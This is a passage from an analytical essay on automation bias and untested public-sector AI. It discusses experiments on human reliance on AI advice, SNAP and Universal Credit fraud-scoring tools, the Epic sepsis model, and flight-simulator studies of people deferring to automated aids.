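Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided the problem of after-the-fact answers by measuring trust before each decision. They recruited 20 doctors online to diagnose 30 invented patients each. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence, and could then revise the choice. The doctor then learned the right answer and rated trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the AI disagreed with the doctor's initial choice on the next case, the researchers compared what the doctor did with the trust rating given just before it.

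Clinicians rely more on a system when they trust it more, but too little trust also led to mistakes. The doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Trust was also linked to reliance among members of the public answering science questions.

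The researchers observed the doctors' trust but didn't assign it, so the trust may not have caused the deference. A doctor who found the cases hard might have both trusted the AI more and deferred to it more. The percentages also come from few decisions, since they cover only 20 doctors and only the cases in which the AI disagreed with them. The doctors' trust also changed as they saw the AI succeed or fail, which is a sounder basis for trust than marketing.

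### People who like AI miss more of its errors

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement above it such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked each statement correct or incorrect. "Scope 3" covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, copying the kinds of error that a language model had made on similar tables.

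They varied three features of the task, each with two versions, and assigned workers at random to the eight resulting conditions:

- Workers who rejected a figure either had to enter the correct one or did not.
- The AI's first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers either could earn a bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10 per cent or could not.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones. They called the overreliance rate (the share of wrong figures marked correct) "undercorrection" and the underreliance rate "overcorrection".

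A week before the task, the researchers surveyed some of the workers about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate overall. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Sceptical workers caught more errors but also tended to reject more correct figures.

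The features the researchers assigned had less effect. The bonus didn't improve accuracy. Workers who had seen three wrong figures at the start treated later figures much as other workers did, perhaps because some hadn't noticed the errors. Workers who had to enter the correct value rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model. Requiring officials to give a written reason whenever they overrule a score may discourage corrections in the same way.

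Some errors were also much harder to catch than others. Workers caught 82 per cent of mistyped or invented figures and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of the errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Scepticism is probably little help to someone who doesn't know what a correct answer would look like.

Beck and colleagues measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so they can't show that liking AI made people careless. Sceptics may simply read tables more carefully. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers had answered the attitude survey, and the rest performed about as well as the respondents who were more favourable to AI. Every worker saw AI suggestions, so the experiment also can't show whether the suggestions made anyone less accurate.

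The sceptics' advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 10 more of every 100 wrong figures than an enthusiast, but also rejects 5 more of every 100 right ones. If four in seven figures are wrong, as in this experiment, the sceptic is about 3.6 percentage points more accurate. If only 5 per cent are wrong, she is about 4 points less accurate. A welfare office that recruited sceptics because of this study could therefore make more wrong decisions if its software is rarely wrong.

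In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) compared AI advice with identical advice from a supposed human source. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them photographs and half generated by AI, and asked which were real. Each face came with a prediction, and half of the predictions were wrong. The researchers randomly attributed the predictions to either AI or people.

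The AI label made no significant difference. Participants followed 45 per cent of the wrong predictions when they seemed to come from AI and 42 per cent when they seemed to come from people, and their accuracy was 66 and 67 per cent respectively. People in an earlier study judged such faces correctly 67 per cent of the time without advice, so their own mistakes would have led them to agree with about 33 per cent of the wrong predictions. Wrong advice from either source evidently misled people.

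Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at following right predictions and rejecting wrong ones, but only if they thought the advice came from AI. Pearson and colleagues gave each participant a sensitivity score, based on how often they followed right predictions and how often they followed wrong ones. A score of 0 means a person followed both equally often, and a score of 3 is close to perfect. The AI group averaged 0.87, and scores were 0.19 lower for each additional point on a five-point scale of favourable attitudes.

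This result is less secure than the one from Beck and colleagues. Participants answered the attitude questions after the task, and the link appeared in only one of the questionnaire's two parts, the negative statements about AI. Also, a link that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. Still, the result points in the same direction as the larger study, which measured attitudes a week in advance.

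In these experiments, people's existing attitudes predicted their reliance on a system better than a new label or text changed it. Promotion could still be responsible for that reliance, because years of advertisements and news stories may have shaped those attitudes in ways that a few minutes of reading can't. But attitudes to AI also come from experience, education and temperament, and none of these researchers traced the sources of their participants' views.

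### The missing experiment

None of these studies exposed working officials or clinicians to real marketing and then measured their decisions. The participants were mostly students and online workers, and the doctors saw no advertising. An experiment could test this by using one fraud score and one set of past cases with known outcomes, including some that the score got wrong. Half of the caseworkers would see the vendor's brochure and demonstration, and half would see a plain description of the software. Researchers would compare how many wrong scores each group accepted and how many correct ones it rejected. They would need to repeat the comparison months later, since the marketing's effect may fade with experience, or last if caseworkers seldom learn which scores were wrong.

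However, caseworkers seldom choose their software and may never see the brochure. The experiment should also recruit the managers who hear the sales pitch, and measure whether the pitch makes them more willing to buy a system without testing it.

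## How organisations come to adopt systems they have not tested

Organisations often start looking for decision software to meet a savings target or deadline, and only then hear what vendors promise. Two cases from late 2026 follow this pattern. US states are buying AI to check cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, which helps about 36 million people buy food. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, for review. According to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), the states are spending millions of dollars on "untested AI systems". Michigan and Nevada have released early results, but these do not show whether the software finds more errors than staff would have found alone.

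### A target and a deadline

Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost from October 2027, depending on their error rate. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) counts 35 states that may have to pay, 13 of them at 15 per cent. The law also cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50 to 25 per cent, so states will have less money for the staff who prevent errors as those errors become more expensive.

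The error rate covers overpayments and underpayments above a small threshold, which was $58 in fiscal 2026. It does not measure fraud, and it leaves out eligible households that a state wrongly refuses. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), an analysis of federal data, notes that states pay no penalty for such refusals. A state can therefore lower its error rate by wrongly denying benefits. Suppose it pays out $1,000,000 a month, including $100,000 in error, for a rate of 10 per cent. It then wrongly cuts off some households with complicated incomes that had been receiving $50,000 but were entitled to $30,000. The rate falls to $80,000 ÷ $950,000, or 8.4 per cent, and the state's share of benefit costs drops from 15 to 10 per cent.

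Before choosing any software, a state could find out where its errors come from and how many eligible households it already refuses. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* examines the sources of error in national data from 2017 to 2023. It finds that self-employment, which is often suspected as a cause, was linked to large errors less often than ordinary employment was. If most large errors come from people who change jobs and forget to report it, a reminder by text message may work better than a risk score.

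States have had little time for this work. They can use their error rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026 to set their first bill, and fiscal 2026 ended in September 2026. Rushing may not lower that bill. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that West Virginia expects its new system to be fully operational by early 2027, which is too late to change either rate.

In the UK, the pressure comes from a savings target. DWP set up Targeted Case Reviews in 2022 to check whether Universal Credit claims are correct. The target for these reviews rose from £2 billion by 2026–27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the NAO, the UK's public spending auditor. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) describes a drive to "scale at pace" to 5,930 full-time reviewers, some employed by a contractor.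 Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the reviews had "delivered" a return of seven to one, but later corrected this to "initially expected to deliver".

### The sales pitch

The software company SAS sells a system that scores SNAP cases by their risk of error. An SAS employee spent three months travelling to dozens of states to discuss their "looming budget crisis" and the company's product. By SAS's own account, some states had not realised how much money they stood to lose, so the company was explaining the problem to them as well as selling a remedy.

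In *Digital procurement governance*, Sanchez-Graells uses "policy irresistibility" for the pressure that can build to adopt a technology when decision-makers believe the hype about it. Writing with Michael Lewis, he argues that governments have lost much of the expertise they would need to judge digital products, so vendors end up defining what is possible. International rankings make officials afraid of falling behind. The promised benefits are narrow and immediate, while the drawbacks are diffuse and appear later, so it is hard to weigh them fairly. Governments then expect their purchasing staff to catch bad products, but they seldom have the technical knowledge or the independence to stop a project their superiors want.

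This account is plausible, but Sanchez-Graells and Lewis base it on policy documents and other people's research, and they did not measure how officials decide. They also cite evidence that many announced pilots never become part of an agency's normal work, so officials evidently can resist a technology, or at least abandon it, once they have tried it.

A buyer could test a vendor's claim by running the product on old cases without showing the vendor the correct answers. SNAP offices are unusually well placed to run this test because their quality-control reviewers already establish the correct benefit for a sample of cases. The sample includes cases that the software wouldn't flag, so a state could count both the errors it misses and the correct cases it flags. The state could also check for bias before the software affects any household, as *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* recommends. The public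 version of the data leaves out households that turned out to be ineligible, but states hold the full records. They would still need analysts to run the test, and many are short of staff.

### A pilot with nothing to compare

Nevada spent about $1 million on the SAS system. In the first two months, caseworkers using it identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments, which a SAS employee called a "prove it" moment. The state's error rate was about 6.5 per cent in fiscal 2025. The Nevada Independent reports that staying at or above 6 per cent would cost the state about $50 million a year, or 5 per cent of benefits. That implies total benefits of about $1 billion a year, or $83 million a month. To get below 6 per cent, Nevada needs to eliminate errors worth a little over half a percentage point, or about $420,000 a month. The $130,000 is just under a third of that, even if every overpayment would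 have counted towards the rate and caseworkers would have missed them all without the software.

Michigan's results are similarly hard to interpret because the state's health department has not disclosed how often its AI case reader flags a correct case. The tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 per review. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, called this "a massive improvement". According to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), he also told state senators that the tool could scan every case "in a perfect environment" before any money went out.

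A simple comparison would answer most of these questions. In *Is This Working?*, Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues suggest using the old method to choose cases for review when the case number is even and the new method when it is odd, then counting the errors found in each group. They say one or two weeks may be enough. They themselves recommend risk scoring, so the proposal doesn't come from opponents of the technology.

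A standard formula for comparing two proportions supports this estimate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions of reviews that find an error. If the old method finds errors in 10 per cent of reviewed cases and the new one in 15 per cent, each group needs about 680 cases. At Michigan's pace of roughly 1,350 reviews a week, the test would take about a week. Detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 2 to 3 per cent would take about 3,800 cases in each group, or nearly six weeks, and someone would have to recheck the refusals.

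Managers may feel that using the old method on half their cases, to compare it with the software, wastes money when every error counts against them. But Zielinskie and colleagues note that states can review only a fraction of cases thoroughly, so many would go without a full review anyway. A comparison is also risky for a manager who has already announced success. The simplest alternative is to compare error rates before and after states adopt the software, but states are changing their other checks at the same time. The official error rate is also a poor guide, because it comes from a small sample and arrives two or three months late.

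### What the pilot may hide

Suppose a welfare agency uses a fraud tool on 100,000 claimants, of whom 2 per cent, or 2,000, are committing fraud. The tool catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent claimants and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 98,000 honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,600 | 9,800 | 11,400 |
| **Not flagged** | 400 | 88,200 | 88,600 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

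The tool classifies 89,800 people correctly, so its accuracy is about 90 per cent. Its precision is only 1,600 ÷ 11,400, or 14 per cent, close to that of the fraud system in the earlier example.

Agencies usually reply that a member of staff checks every flag. Suppose the reviewers overturn 30 per cent of the false flags and keep all the true ones. They clear 2,940 honest people, but the agency still pursues 8,460 people, of whom 6,860 (81 per cent) have done nothing wrong. Honest people would be a minority of those pursued only if the reviewers overturned about 84 per cent of the false flags.

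The same tool can look excellent in a pilot. If the agency had picked 11,400 claimants at random, it would have found about 228 cases of fraud. The tool finds 1,600, so the agency can truthfully report that it finds seven times as much fraud as random selection would. If the pilot examines only flagged claims, the agency also won't learn about the 400 frauds that the tool missed.

The number of false flags depends heavily on how readily the tool flags claimants, which the agency can often adjust. A stricter setting might catch only half the fraud but wrongly flag just 1 per cent of honest claimants, producing 1,000 true flags and 980 false ones. Choosing between these settings means deciding how many honest people to investigate to catch another 600 frauds, and an agency that doesn't know its false-flag rate has made that choice without realising it.

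### A contract that restricts inspection

A buyer who skipped these tests before signing may find them harder to run afterwards. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that AI developers don't have to explain how their products work, and that many call the information proprietary. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that thousands of people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who sued the state over the cuts, found that the state had not projected their size. For more than a year and a half, nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. De Liban eventually worked it out himself, so the state probably could have too.

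Contract terms can also make it hard to leave a supplier. Sanchez-Graells and Lewis criticise the European Commission for advising governments to consider leaving intellectual property with the contractor. An agency that owns neither the software nor the improvements it paid for has little leverage when it later asks for an inspection. A larger company may also buy the supplier. These terms affect a lot of public spending. In *AI and the Public Sector*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) counts more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts in the UK, reportedly worth £3.35 billion.

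Governments themselves restrict inspection when they think openness would help fraudsters. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) reports that the French social security agency refused to release its scoring code because that would "give fraudsters the keys". This is a reasonable argument for hiding which details raise a claimant's score, but not for hiding how often the score is wrong, since a fraudster can't do much with a false-positive rate. A contract could keep the code secret and still let outside testers run the system on cases the agency chooses and publish the error rates. Agencies are in the greatest hurry before they sign, but that is also when they have the most power to insist on these terms.

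### Rollout

Amanda Renteria, who heads the non-profit Code for America, advises states to try a system in a few small counties first and to watch for sharp drops in the number of people found eligible. Offices that start later can then serve as a comparison group for those that start early, but only until every office uses the system.

The published results for the current systems are mostly counts of errors found or money saved.

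| System | Status in late 2026 | Published results | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan SNAP case reader | In use | $150,000 in potential errors from 17,500 reviews | False flags |
| Nevada SNAP risk score | In use | $130,000 in monthly overpayments | False flags, comparison group |
| West Virginia SNAP risk score | Not yet fully operational | None reported | Performance in the state |
| Florida SNAP error tool | $4 million approved | None reported | Performance in the state |
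| Universal Credit advances model | In use since 2021 | Direct savings, rejected requests, differences between groups | Cost |
| Universal Credit review selection | Limited live test | None apparent | Accuracy, false flags |

Nevada has said its system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. The state would need to recheck a sample of denied and delayed cases to be sure.

In the newest UK test, DWP uses an AI model to help choose Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A good evaluation would mix the model's choices with randomly chosen claims and not tell reviewers which were which, because reviewers may search harder if they know a claim looked suspicious. DWP could also try the model on the more than one million claims it had reviewed by March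 2025, but it selected those because they seemed risky, so the results wouldn't show how the model treats ordinary claims. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. The interviews help explain the process but can't measure how well DWP selects claims.

DWP's older model shows how long it can take for results to appear. Since 2021 it has scored requests for advances, which are repayable loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP introduced it after auditors reported 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, during which staff rejected about 7,000 requests it had flagged. DWP did not say whether the model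 had saved more than it cost, but credits its wider set of controls with preventing far more fraud.

A DWP spokesperson described the model as "three times better at identifying fraud risk". That could be true even if most of the requests it flags are not fraudulent. For example, if the comparison is with random selection and 2 per cent of all requests are fraudulent, only 6 per cent of the flagged requests would be fraudulent.

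The department has also published some evidence against the model. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024 that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. A later analysis found that the model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, although their referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it.

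In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year and how many of those referrals were upheld. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. This wording does not seem to cover the advances model, because that model refers requests to an employee who can reject them, not to a fraud investigator.

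### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals went through a similar sequence with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offered a sepsis prediction model to its hospital customers, and hundreds adopted it. Few independent results were available until Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* in 2021. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and checked which patients had developed sepsis.

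Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

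The researchers also asked what the model added to the judgement of doctors and nurses. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not promptly treated with antibiotics, or 7 per cent of all sepsis cases. Counting every detection can overstate what a model adds, because staff may already be treating some of the patients it flags, just as caseworkers would have caught some of the errors that a SNAP tool flags.

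Epic disputed the findings, arguing that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 the company released a revised version and recommended that hospitals first train it on their own patients' data. The study covered one hospital system and an old version of the model, so its figures don't describe sepsis software in 2026. But Michigan Medicine ran the test with records it already had, and other hospitals could have done the same before switching the alerts on.

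### The case against predicting people's futures

Testing may not be enough if the whole approach is flawed. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make this argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person on the strength of the prediction. Examples include predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or a pupil will drop out of school. They studied eight such systems and identified seven recurring problems:

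- A decision can change the outcome, so a good prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a good decision.
- The data often measure a substitute, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people a system judges may differ from those whose records trained it.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict from any available data.
- Technical adjustments can't remove unfairness that comes from unequal social conditions.
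- People can't easily contest a prediction about something that hasn't happened.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues argue that the seven problems undermine developers' claims that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient. They argue that anyone who wants to use such a system should first have to show that it avoids the problems.

The best evidence on predictability comes from a contest that Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about more than 4,000 families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables. Machine learning has improved a lot since then, but a better model can't recover information that the records don't contain.

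The argument applies only partly to SNAP and Universal Credit. Whether a household reported its rent correctly is a fact about the present, which an official can check against the lease, and a claimant can use the same lease to contest a flag. The problems with substitute data and unfamiliar cases remain. For example, a model trained on past investigations may flag the kinds of people officials used to suspect.

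Defenders of prediction reply that people make bad decisions too. The national SNAP error rate, including underpayments, was 10.62 per cent in fiscal 2025. In courts, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without any increase in crime. The estimate comes from a simulation with New York City data, so it doesn't show what judges would do with the algorithm's advice. Still, it is a serious objection to the assumption that human judgement is the safe option. An agency that rejects software also has to check claims somehow. Before DWP introduced its advances model, it required every applicant to attend a meeting in person, which burdened honest people too.

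If a tool really could bring Nevada below the 6 per cent threshold, delaying it for a year might cost the state $50 million. This is a strong argument against rejecting such tools outright, but a weak one against testing them, because half the cases would get the new tool during the test. Nobody can tell whether human decisions are worse than the software's without measuring both on the same cases.

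### Hype, austerity and the politics of fraud

Budget pressure explains the timing of the SNAP purchases better than enthusiasm for AI does. Chatbots had been well known for years before states began to fear the new penalties. Those penalties gave states reason to tighten their checks with or without AI, and some of their responses involve no AI. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, reports that states are demanding more documents and making households prove their eligibility more often. Nevada now reviews eligibility twice a year instead of once.

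In the UK, the politics of fraud also seems to matter more than enthusiasm for AI. DWP's plans include up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff and new legal powers, and the advances model's savings are tiny compared with its multi-billion-pound targets. A focus on fraud can also make false flags seem more acceptable. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by Foxglove, which campaigns against such systems, quotes the head of Universal Credit saying that "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". In Michigan, Knezek said that the case reader could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although most SNAP payment errors are unintentional.

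Older cases also count against hype as the main cause. Michigan automated its unemployment fraud decisions in 2013 and Australia began its Robodebt scheme in 2016, long before the boom in generative AI. Both governments wanted to recover money from claimants.

Hype may better explain why officials choose AI over other remedies and ask so few questions about it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists hype among the barriers to better digital government. It criticises the government's supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving and warns that civil servants learn from such figures that over-optimism will be rewarded. Austerity also can't explain every untested system, since hospitals adopted Epic's model with no fraud to catch or error-rate penalty to avoid. Convenience may have mattered more to them, because Epic already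 supplied their records software.

Comparing states could help separate these explanations. Nine states had SNAP error rates below 6 per cent in fiscal 2025 and would owe nothing in fiscal 2028 based on those rates. If they are buying AI as eagerly as the 35 states that may have to pay, budget pressure explains less than the timing suggests, although a state just under the threshold also has reason to worry about crossing it.

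## How people come to accept wrong advice

The employee who reviews an automated system's output may be the last person able to stop an error before it reaches a claimant or patient. Much of what psychologists know about this role comes from aviation, where automatic warnings and checklists had become common by the 1990s. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran a series of flight-simulator experiments in that decade and called what they found automation bias. They and later researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

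### The flight-simulator experiments

In a 1999 experiment, 80 students each used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the correct button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

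Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

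Yet the aided group did better overall, as the averages in Skitka's report for NASA show.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong, so it helped overall despite causing new errors. If students behaved the same way whatever the error rate, such an aid would stop being useful once it was wrong about roughly one event in five.

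### Saving effort

The simulator could not show whether students followed wrong instructions because they skipped the gauges or because they read them and believed the aid instead. To separate these explanations, Skitka used written scenarios in which students did not have to check the gauges themselves. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

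A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They usually went with whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students, who imagined a similar conflict in a car, averaged −0.01. People seem to weigh contrary evidence sensibly when they see it and know how reliable it is. This suggests that most of the students who made mistakes in the simulator had not looked at the gauges.

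The averages don't show that, in the plane scenario, some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Someone reading a scenario at a desk also has more time to think than someone steering a plane.

Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured checking directly in a study of electronic prescribing. When participants had software to warn them of unsafe prescriptions, they spent a smaller share of their time viewing the information needed to check safety themselves. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more prescribing errors. This link is only a correlation, but it fits the result of the scenarios.

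Checking was also unusually easy in the simulator. It took a second, because the gauges were on the same screen as the aid, and they were never wrong. A caseworker who doubts a fraud score may need a week to phone an employer, get a payslip and decide whether to believe it. If people skip a check as easy as the simulator's, caseworkers will probably skip this one too.

### Deferring to a machine

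According to Aviation Today, Skitka suggests that people treat computers as authority figures, partly because they think computers are smarter than they are. Her colleagues' work with pilots seems to support this. During a simulated flight, a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

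In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. The pilots may have deferred to the computer or may not have checked its advice, and some may not have known which. An official who says she looked at the whole file before approving a recommendation may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

A better test of authority is to give people the same advice and change only its supposed source. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with almost 20,000 participants, including several of this kind. In one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, 319 people played a game in which they decided whether to cooperate with a partner. They relied more on advice when it supposedly came from AI than when it supposedly came from a human expert, even when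 the advice contradicted other information they had.

Other experiments found no preference for AI advice over human advice. In the study of real and generated faces by Pearson and colleagues, people followed wrong predictions about equally often whether they seemed to come from AI or from people. Gaube and colleagues tested radiologists and other doctors on chest X-rays. The radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they relied on it anyway. Respect for machines may explain some errors, but people evidently also follow advice from sources they don't particularly respect.

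### The first answer on the screen

Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, could explain why the radiologists followed advice they rated poorly. Agudo and colleagues tested this by asking participants to judge whether defendants were guilty and varying when they saw an AI's estimate. Romeo and Conti report that participants who saw the estimate before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

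Hiding the advice until later has drawbacks, however. When Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders among radiologists and cardiologists, showing the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy, but it also made wrong answers more influential. Among doctors who judged first, some stuck to their initial view when the AI disagreed, and others became complacent after it agreed.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring and automation bias separately in the same experts. Twenty-eight people who worked in pathology, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with estimates from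 a real AI model.

For anchoring, the researchers looked at how far each expert moved towards the AI. A common measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if a wrong AI estimate turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one. They called a judgement correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one type of DNA test.

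The two measures can give different results. Suppose an expert first estimates 40 per cent, the AI estimates 20 and the expert settles on 31. The expert has moved 9 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.45, but the judgement is still "above 25". If the three figures were 30, 10 and 21, the weight would also be 0.45, but the expert's judgement would have changed to "below 25". If the true figure is above 25, only the second case counts as automation bias.

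The experts made 560 assessments with the AI. In 38 of them, about 7 per cent, the experts changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, they corrected a wrong judgement after seeing a right estimate. Switching sides of the 25 per cent threshold to follow the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good, although on average the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages, from about 14 points away to about 12.

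The figure of 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the AI's wrong estimates must have misled people more than 7 per cent of the time. However, no group repeated the task without AI, and an expert who looks at the same image twice may give two different answers, so some of the 38 reversals may have had other causes.

Anchoring was much more widespread. The expert's final estimate tended to be 4.4 points higher when the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, and 5.5 points higher when the expert's own first estimate was 10 points higher. Giving the AI nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because the average of two equally accurate estimates with unrelated errors is more accurate than either. But the experts also moved towards the AI when it was wrong, though less far.

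### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The experts abandoned correct judgements for wrong AI estimates in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But they moved further towards the AI's estimates when rushed, with an average weight of advice of 0.54 versus 0.48 (*p* = .017).

The mistakes also seemed larger under time pressure. When the AI misled them, the experts were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it. That comparison covers only 19 cases on each side, and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

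When people are short of time may also matter. Cao and colleagues separately varied how long 40 people had with a problem before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. Romeo and Conti report that less time afterwards increased anchoring, while more time beforehand encouraged people to trust their own judgement. The effects depended on the task, and people resisted the AI better on spatial reasoning than on estimating how many objects they saw.

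A countdown is a poor imitation of pressure at work, which usually comes from a long queue of cases. A pathologist or caseworker with too many files can choose to spend longer on the difficult ones. She may also be tired by the afternoon, which a short experiment can't reproduce.

### Shared responsibility

People tend to put in less effort in groups than alone. In an experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. She suggested that people treat an automated aid as another member of the group and leave part of the job to it. In the simulator, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). However, they gave these answers after the task, so some may have been rationalizing their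 mistakes.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. She compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which one student acted as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, meant to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so they may have been too busy to watch closely. The same could be true of a supervisor who countersigns a caseworker's decisions between meetings.

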